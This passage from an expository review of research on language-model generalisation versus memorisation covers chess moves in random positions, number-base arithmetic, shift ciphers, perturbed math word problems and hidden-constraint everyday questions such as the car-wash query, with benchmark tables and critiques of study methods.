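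On 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, the model made four illegal moves. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay put because it shields its own king. The model had learned how each piece moves, which is the same on any board, but detecting a pin requires combining the positions of at least three pieces.

Schultz's model followed the rules even more reliably. On randomly generated boards unlike anything in normal play, 99.6% of the moves it chose were legal. A transformer trained on enough chess can therefore learn to follow the rules in positions very different from those in its training data. General-purpose language models are also trained on a lot of chess, but it is mixed in with everything else.

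### From common positions to random ones

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose models on 1,500 positions in three equal groups:

- Common positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Near-familiar positions, reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start. None of them is in the database.
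- Random positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to return a move and a short justification. Pleiss and colleagues scored the moves by centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and the loss is how much worse Stockfish rates the player's position after the move than before it. If White's move cuts its lead from the equivalent of 1.5 pawns to 0.9, the loss is 60 centipawns. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum.

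Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 took the test in March 2026 at their lowest reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

| | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average centipawn loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average centipawn loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

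Claude's rate of illegal moves in random positions is partly due to a limit on reply length. In 200 of the 500 positions, it started writing out its reasoning, against instructions, and reached the 1,024-token limit. The researchers counted a reply as illegal if the limit cut it off before it gave a legal move. Among the replies that finished, 54.3% of the moves were illegal, close to Gemini's rate.

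Three OpenAI models showed the same decline. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the only one to beat random legal moves, and only in common positions. This comparison favors the random player, which chose from a list of legal moves and so never incurred the penalty of 1,000 for illegal moves. But even when Pleiss and colleagues left out the illegal moves, none of the OpenAI models beat random play in random positions without substantial reasoning. In common positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random ones.

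Leela Chess Zero, which the researchers included as a specialist, made no illegal moves. An engine like Leela gets its legal moves from a move generator, so this isn't evidence that its network learned the rules better. Its average loss of 25 centipawns is more informative, though it had two seconds to search each position.

Across three generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the overall share of illegal moves fell from 75% to 41% and then to 34%. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress is slowing, particularly in random positions, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The scores are also dated, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more without written reasoning.

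### Are the random positions just harder?

Besides differing in familiarity, the three groups differ in how often the player to move was in check, which happened in 54% of the random positions, 3.4% of the near-familiar ones and 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal.

In one of the random positions, White is in check and has a pawn one step away from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured a piece with a knight, but neither move dealt with the check. Promoting such a pawn is usually a good move, so the pawn is a misleading cue here. With more reasoning, GPT-5 responded to the check but gave up a winning position.

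Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random group came in positions with a check. Checks don't explain the whole decline, though, because in positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in the near-familiar group to 51.7% in the random group.

Pleiss and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effects of novelty and difficulty on move quality. Leela's results suggest that difficulty matters a good deal. Its average loss was about 4 centipawns in its best group and 54 in its worst, a factor of nearly 14, while GPT-5's loss with minimal reasoning was about 16 times higher in random positions than in common ones. But Leela also learned from more ordinary positions, so its decline probably reflects some novelty too.

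They regard illegal moves as stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and checking them takes a limited number of steps. A player who has mastered the rules should slow down on a strange board but not break the rules more often. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which people had to detect double checks. When letters replaced the usual piece symbols, both experts and novices took longer, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

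This is a good reply to the idea that the rules get harder, but it doesn't remove the confound. Suppose a model has learned how the pieces move but doesn't account for its king's safety. Nearly all of its moves will be legal in a quiet opening, but most will be illegal when its king is in check. The same gap in knowledge produces very different rates of illegal moves in the two groups, even if the positions are equally familiar. For future work, Pleiss and colleagues propose a fairer comparison that uses rare positions that could arise in a real game, matched for material and number of legal moves.

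The board notation may also have affected the results. The models read each position as a compact string of letters and digits, which may split into familiar tokens for a common position but unusual fragments for a random one. Pleiss and colleagues tried two ways of writing the move but only one way of describing the board, so some of the illegal moves could come from misreading where the pieces are.

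### What reasoning adds

Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning effort. The figures below are for moves written as a starting square and a destination.

| GPT-5 | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Illegal moves, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 |
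| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Reduction in loss, centipawns | 46 | 371 | 551 |
| Reduction in loss, per cent | 83% | 84% | 66% |

Random positions showed the largest absolute gain but the smallest relative gain. The same holds for moves in standard chess notation, with reductions of 77%, 85% and 65%. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the relative gain because the models had much more room to improve in random positions. They conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, although elsewhere they call this one interpretation of the data.

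The results give little support to the idea that reasoning mostly helped GPT-5 retrieve stored positions. Reasoning removed about four-fifths of the illegal moves even on random boards, where there was nothing similar to retrieve. The remaining illegal moves came almost entirely from positions with a check, where 21.9% of moves were illegal, compared with 0.9% in the other random positions. The relative gain was also at least as large in near-familiar positions as in common ones, whereas we would expect it to be smaller if it depended on how well the model remembered a position.

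Pleiss and colleagues also divide the percentage gain by the number of tokens GPT-5 used. The improvement per thousand tokens was 22.5% in common positions, 7.2% in near-familiar ones and 3.8% in random ones. But the model used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a random one, and no improvement can exceed 100%. Even if GPT-5 had played every random position perfectly, its improvement would have been 5.9% per thousand tokens, still the lowest of the three, so the measure mostly shows that unfamiliar positions take longer to work through.

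Moderate reasoning effort made GPT-5 much more reliable in unfamiliar positions, but it still played far worse there than in common positions, where it played like a strong human player. It lost 287 centipawns per move in the unfamiliar positions, roughly the value of a knight or a bishop, and any competent opponent would have beaten it.

### Small specialists and outside checkers

A high score on chess puzzles may be weak evidence of how well a model copes with other positions. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a tiny language model with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves. On new puzzles where the goal is checkmate in one to three moves, a version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found the right move 82% of the time. ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found it 28% of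 the time.

Another version of KinGPT learned from positions in games that Stockfish played against itself. On the same puzzles, only 28.3% of its moves were legal, compared with 98.5% for the version trained on puzzles, and it found the right move 2% of the time. Tang takes this as evidence that the type of training position largely determines whether a model makes legal moves. However, the version trained on games had only about 55,000 training positions, less than 0.5% as many as the puzzle version, so the amount of data could explain much of the gap.

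Small changes to the prompt also had erratic effects. When Tang added a line giving the number of moves to checkmate, the share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20% for one general language model and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for another of the same size trained on the same text. ChessGPT's developers had reported that a similar hint raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, but in Tang's test the gain was less than three percentage points.

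Tang's remedy is to have a chess program check each move and send bad ones back with feedback, for up to ten attempts. This raised the share of positions in which the second general model produced a legal move from 19.3% to 95.3%, and its accuracy from 1.2% to 21.2%. The gain in legal moves is useful in practice, but the gain in accuracy is little evidence of the model's chess ability, because the feedback listed the legal moves and the checker used Stockfish to recognise a right answer. If a position has 35 legal moves and one of them is right, ten random picks from the list would find it about 25% of the time.

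With feedback from the checker, ChessGPT found the right move in 34% of positions, whereas ten independent attempts included the right move in 59%. A checker can block illegal moves, but the model still has to come up with a good one.

### What human experts remember

Human experts also depend on familiar patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position briefly and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Experts remembered far more than novices when the position came from a real game, but they did not have this large advantage when the pieces were rearranged at random (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015, *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*). Chase and Simon concluded that experts see a real position as a few familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, which a random arrangement breaks up, and that they don't have better memories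 in general.

Gong and colleagues largely repeated the experiment with 25 rated players and 25 people who couldn't correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. After five seconds with a position from a real game, the players recalled chunks that differed from the non-players' on almost every measure. Among the rated players, the stronger ones tended to recall larger chunks.

Later work corrected the claim about random positions. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies of chess, other games, music, programming and several other fields. Experts remembered random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results, so expertise accounts for about 8% to 17% of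 the variation in recall.

Chunk theory predicts experts' small advantage on random boards. A random board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, such as a rook beside a king, and an expert knows many more of these groups than a novice does. Mészáros's network similarly declined only in part, and still moved the pieces correctly on boards where it no longer evaluated the whole position correctly.

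But remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move. A player who can't take in a strange board at a glance can keep looking at it and work out what each piece attacks. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on their random positions, so they can't say how much worse an expert's moves would be in them, or how much extra time the expert would need to make up for it.

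## Arithmetic, ciphers and word problems with changed details

In the chess experiments, unfamiliar positions were often harder as well, so it was difficult to tell how much of the drop in performance came from novelty. Arithmetic and short word puzzles let researchers keep the procedure a task needs and change only a convention, such as the number base, or a surface detail, such as a name. A system that has learned the procedure should do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered answers should do worse, because changing a convention or a number usually changes the answer.

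### One sum in two number bases

To add 25 and 36 in base 10, we first add 5 and 6. That makes eleven, which is one ten with one left over, so we write 1 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 61.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Eleven is now one nine with two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The left column again comes to 6, so the answer is 62. To check this, 25 in base 9 means 2 × 9 + 5 = 23 and 36 means 3 × 9 + 6 = 33. Together they make 56, which is 6 × 9 + 2.

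The procedure is the same in both bases, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. For a system trained on ordinary text, though, "25 + 36" is a misleading cue. It has nearly always gone with 61, which is also a valid base-9 number and so doesn't look wrong. (Sums that need no carrying, such as 23 + 14, have the same answer in both bases, so they can't separate memory from calculation.)

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

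In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks on this principle and gave them to four language models of the time, including GPT-4. For most tasks, they tested each model with and without the instruction to think step by step.

A model could fail such a test simply because it had missed the instruction about the new rule. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 30 follows 28. GPT-4's results were:

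| Number base | Next number (the check) | Two-digit sums, answer only | Two-digit sums, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 60% |
| 16 | 100% | 63% | 74% |
| 11 | 91% | 38% | 57% |
| 9 | 90% | 23% | 39% |

GPT-4 could usually count in the new base but often couldn't add in it. Although bases 9 and 11 are closest to ten, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text because programmers use them. Wu and colleagues accept that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, since its sums have more digits on average, but that could hardly explain a fall in accuracy from 100% to 23%.

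Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy with written steps from 39% to 88% in base 9 and from 60% to almost 100% in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that the gains were levelling off before the gap had closed. But 16 examples are far too few to teach addition from scratch, so they probably cued GPT-4 to use a procedure it had mostly learned already.

In the chess version, the models had to classify the first four moves of a game as legal or illegal. When Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, GPT-4's accuracy when it wrote out its steps fell from 88% to 54%. Half of the openings were legal, so this was little better than guessing, even though GPT-4 could always identify where the swapped pieces started. The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained only on ordinary games nearly always produced legal moves from shuffled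 starting positions. GPT-4 also had trouble with an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, correctly predicting the output of 25% of the test programs, compared with 74% in real Python.

Scores on the ordinary and altered versions tended to rise and fall together. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy when it wrote out its steps fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. On most tasks, the models that did best on the ordinary version also did best on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combined some general skill with a good deal of memorisation, and that ordinary test scores are still informative.

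Accuracy sometimes rose when the details changed. When the researchers swapped north and south on a map, GPT-4's accuracy at placing objects fell from 98% to 71%, but the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 95%. The swapped map may have been somewhat familiar to the models, because some graphics software measures height downwards from the top of the screen.

### Ciphers and likely answers

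In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted failures like these from how language models learn. A model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text, so they reasoned that it should do better on tasks that are common in such text. It should also lean towards answers that look like ordinary text, even when only one answer can be right.

They tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding means moving each letter back, and the method is the same for all 25 possible shifts. But three shifts are much more common online than the rest. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

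GPT-4, answering without step-by-step prompting, decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2, although anyone who can move letters back one or three places can surely move them back two. How often each shift appears in text doesn't fully explain these differences, because 13 was the most common shift in the text that McCoy and colleagues examined but came third in accuracy.

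Accuracy also depended on how likely the hidden message was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in scrambled order. Its mistakes could be fluent. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a message given the coded letters is proportional to

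P(letters | message) × P(message).

The first factor measures how well the message fits the code, and the second measures how likely the message is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message but one, so the second has no effect. An imperfect decoder gives some weight to wrong messages. Suppose the correct message fits the code ten times as well as a more fluent one, but the fluent one is 1,000 times as likely in ordinary text. The decoder then favors the fluent message by 100 to 1. A preference for likely wording therefore causes the most errors when the model has learned the procedure poorly.

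GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, a phrase about 150 times less common on web pages. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), two phrases that are about equally common, so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself.

McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for language models, not impossible. The same group later tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better on many of the tasks but still had more trouble with the same kinds of items.

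### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of school mathematics problems. Its questions and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, which need more work, and versions with an extra clause that doesn't change the correct answer. All 25 models they tested wrote out their steps, so any failures occurred during slow answering.

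| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 31% | 4% | 10% |

Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models couldn't reason logically and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. The drops in the third column only weakly support this, since the best models' scores hardly fell. The results in the fourth column reflect difficulty as much as novelty.

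Critics also questioned the statistics. If a model gets 80 of 100 original problems right, its score has a margin of error of about eight points, which is larger than many of the drops. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that several of the findings were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that this follows from their critics' assumptions but rejected those assumptions. In their view, anyone who really understands a problem will solve it whatever the people in it are called, so a model that gets it right with one name and wrong with another has shown a weakness. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that average scores fall.

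Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this accounted for half of the remaining cases. When they reworded the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change with any of the new prompts.

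With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance, so these results don't prove that the other models were unaffected. But the larger numbers weaken one of the original study's more persuasive findings, that 21 of the 25 models did unusually well on the originals. All the models took the same 100 problems, so if those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had memorised anything.

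### Clauses that shouldn't matter

The largest drops came from the irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In school problems, a number that follows "but" usually has to go into the calculation, so the clause is misleading here.

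*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many such clauses aren't clearly irrelevant. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released these problems, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 judged the added clause irrelevant in only 117 of them. In one of the rejected problems, the added clause was that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which could well affect the total.

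On the full set, the drops were about as large as in 2024. On the 117 problems that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The post cites this as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model and was in the original study. Its drop disappeared too, so the choice of problems explains the result better than progress between models does.

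The filter may also have kept the easiest clauses, since a clause that GPT-5.5 confidently labels irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because there was also no detectable drop with a more lenient filter that kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the earlier mistakes, however. In another of the original problems, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19. The solver is told that prices were 10% lower last year and has to work out what Liam should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

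### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much shorter problem, which they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If she has two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is his sister too.

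They made four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another, whether or not the prompt encouraged it to think carefully. Across all four versions, GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Every other conventional language model in the main comparison averaged below 40%.

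As a control, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence but asked how many girls there are in total. The correct answer is the same, and the models did well on every version, so they could evidently read the problem, count Alice as a girl and add one. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same structure behind different numbers. But the control doesn't require taking the brother's point of view, so the models may have been unreliable at that step. This could explain the low average accuracy, but not why accuracy varied so much when only the numbers changed.

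When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions. The model also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it failed when the problem mentioned both. The small networks trained on lookup tables failed in a similar way on combinations that their data didn't support.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem had leaked into its training data. The Llama experiment shows that a leak could have this effect. It is less clear whether a leak happened, because Anthropic released the model only a month after the problem appeared.

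Reasoning models did better but were not all reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3%, although it solved 94% of the much harder problems in a standard mathematics test. Across three newer versions of the puzzle, o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70%, and their scores varied little. The largest conventional models stayed below 20%. Each puzzle had only four to six versions, so it is hard to tell what made some of them so difficult.

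### How far the gaps have closed

Models that write out their reasoning now solve altered school word problems almost as well as familiar ones. Changing only names and numbers already made a negligible difference to GPT-4o in 2024, and in the 2026 rerun, adding clearly irrelevant clauses barely lowered accuracy.

It is harder to say how current models would handle unusual number bases and ciphers, because the results above come from models of 2023 and 2024. GPT-6 Astra does arithmetic faultlessly without written reasoning, which is a big improvement in fast answering, but we can't infer from a perfect score on ordinary sums how well a model adds in base 9. The rerun of the word problems isn't evidence about fast answering, because its prompts asked for written steps.

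The old drops in accuracy don't show a general limit on what language models can work out. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, so Claude can't have memorised a proof. The proof was released in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that language models can't reason logically was at most true of the models they tested. However, finding a proof like this takes a lot of slow work, so it is much weaker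 evidence about how models do when they have to answer at once.

### Rewriting the problem first

One way to deal with an unfamiliar problem is to turn it into a familiar one. To add 25 and 36 in base 9, a model can convert them to 23 and 33 in base 10, add those to get 56, and convert the result back to 62 in base 9. This takes more steps, but the model has practised base-10 addition many times.

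Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, tested rewriting more broadly. They used eight models and two sets of 1,064 problems from mathematics, logic and programming. A language model rewrote each problem without seeing the answer, and automatic checks, backed by human audits of a sample, looked for any change in meaning. There were three kinds of rewrite:

- Decomposition spells out the smaller goals within a problem.
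- Typed reformulation presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning instead of calculation.
- Concept reduction removes the story and states the underlying relations, sometimes in symbols.

The models then solved the original and rewritten problems with the same step-by-step prompt. On the first set, they averaged 56.0% on the original problems. Picking the best wording for each problem and model would raise the average to 83.6%, but this is an upper bound, because finding the best wording meant checking which answers were right.

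Part of that gain comes from having several chances. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the original problems in one attempt, and six attempts at the same wording raised the share it solved at least once to 54.8%. That share was 60.3% with the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original and a fixed set of the structured rewrites, so the structured rewrites helped considerably more than extra attempts or a change of phrasing.

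The effect of rewriting a problem depended on the kind of rewrite. On multiple-choice problems, typed reformulation lowered accuracy by about 24 points, while decomposition raised it by 17. Concept reduction raised accuracy by 34 points on problems that call for an explanation, but this figure overstates the gain because it counts a problem as solved if any of three rewrites worked.

For a practical test, Zhang and colleagues recorded which rewrite suited which type of problem in the first set. They gave these results to GPT-4o and had it choose whether and how to rewrite each problem in the second set. A filter rejected rewrites that seemed to change the task.

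| How the rewrite was chosen | Share of problems rewritten | Change in accuracy on those problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the learned preferences | 18.7% | +11.0 points |
| At random, with the same mix and filter | 18.1% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o without the preferences | 19.5% | −5.6 points |

The three methods rewrote different problems, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, random choices with the same filter gained almost nothing, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the learned preferences. With the preferences, GPT-4o also turned only 1.3% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 13.0% without them.

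Since most problems kept their original wording, accuracy on the whole second set rose by only about two points. The weakest model gained the most. On the problems that GPT-4o rewrote using the preferences, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 31 points and GPT-5-mini by two. Without the two Llama models, the average gain on those problems was 6.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the rewritten problems were closer to the models' training data, so a more familiar cue is only one possible explanation. Clearer wording could also help by leaving less to work out. Their second set came from the same eight collections as the first, so the preferences may not apply to other kinds of problem.

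## Everyday questions in which the obvious cue misleads

Unlike most school word problems, everyday questions often leave out the most important fact because it seems too obvious to mention. In February 2026 one such question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so they have to drive, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

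In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Over ten more runs, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The usual reason for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still chose walking. A right answer is weak evidence that a model took the car into account, since two Perplexity models chose driving on the first run only because walking burns calories and growing the food to replace them causes pollution.

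People weren't perfect either. Of 10,000 who got the same two options, 71.5% chose driving.

Newer models answer the famous wording correctly. Opper's *I want to wash my car* records a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 all chose driving and explained that the car has to be at the car wash. The question was well known by then, so the answer may have been in their training data.

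### Why the short distance wins

The short distance is a misleading cue because in most text it is a good reason to walk. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. The odds that a language model gives the wrong answer rather than the right one depend on how often each cue and its usual response appeared together in training. If the distance cue and its response were 100 times as common as the car-wash cue and its response, and both cues suggested their answers equally strongly, the odds would be about 100 to 1 in favor of walking. McCoy and colleagues explained errors in decoding ciphers in a similar way.

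The derivation assumes that the rest of the question doesn't affect which cue the model relies on. This is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues accept that a model may do better if it has often seen the two cues together in training. On their 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong option, models usually answered correctly, with error rates ranging from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

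### Changing the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the need for the car each affect the answer. They gave seven open models the question and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word, so the models had to answer fast. The score was

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, a score of 2.2 means walking is about nine times as likely as driving, and a negative score means driving is more likely.

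The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated the car's presence as a firm requirement would have a negative car-wash score at every distance.

| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | First tested distance at which it prefers driving, coffee shop | Same, car wash |
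|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Every model was more inclined to drive to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so the need for the car clearly had some effect. But at short distances it wasn't enough to make six of the seven models prefer driving. Qwen3-32B still preferred walking when the car wash was a kilometre away.

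In each model, the car-wash curve had nearly the same S-shape as the coffee-shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but averaged 2.0 to 10.1 lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden constraint shifts the decision curve without flattening it. In other words, the models weigh the constraint against the distance, even though the constraint alone should determine the answer.

The similar shapes are weaker evidence than the wrong answers. Even a model that always gave priority to bringing the car could become surer about driving as the distance grew, since a long trip is another reason to drive. GPT-OSS-120B might be such a model, as it favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues think it was right only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its slight preference for walking 10 metres to replace a flat tyre supports their explanation, although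 that scenario is less clear-cut because driving on a flat tyre is also a bad idea.

Models can follow a hidden constraint over an obvious cue such as a low price. When the cheaper shop couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose the more expensive one at every price difference tested.

### Which requirements models miss

To see how common these failures are, Li and colleagues wrote a test of 500 prompts and ran it on 14 models, collecting ten answers to each prompt. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint ruled out the obvious answer. The models' accuracy on these averaged 84.2% but varied with the kind of constraint.

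| Unstated requirement | Example of a violation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The object has to be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window has to be met | Going to a store that is closed | 81.7% |
| The place has to offer the service | Tyre repair at a gas station | 83.9% |
| The method has to be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

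On questions of the car-wash type, scores ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a very short distance, to 84.3% with a weak one.

The researchers also rewrote the prompts to remove the constraint, for example by saying that the trip to the car wash was to buy a gift card. Average accuracy on these versions was only 73.9%, even though the obvious cue now pointed to the right answer. This suggests that some models had learned to prefer the cautious option whether or not it was necessary. The rewrites couldn't prove this because they changed too much else, including the length of the prompts, which differed by about ten words on average.

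### Scoring questions in pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of almost identical questions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, since a person can't carry a couch home but can easily carry a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed that action.

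They then calculated each model's selectivity:

S = p(constrained choice when the constraint applies) − p(constrained choice when it doesn't).

The constrained choice is the one the constraint would require, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always responds correctly to the constraint has a selectivity of 1, while one that always chooses driving has a selectivity of 0, even though it scores 100% on ordinary car-wash questions.

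GPT-5.4, for example, made the constrained choice 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Its accuracy would be 92% on a test with only the first kind of question. It was right 69% of the time on the second kind, so its accuracy across both was (92 + 69)/2 = 80.5%.

| | Constrained choice when it applies | Constrained choice when it doesn't | Selectivity | Accuracy across both |
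|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 70% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | 93% |

Ordinary accuracy is too high by half the difference between how often a model applies an absent constraint and how often it misses a real one. For GPT-5.4 the rates are 31% and 8%, so the excess is about 11 points. All ten models in the study applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so ordinary accuracy was too high for all of them. The two measures also ranked the models differently, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on ordinary accuracy but fourth on selectivity.

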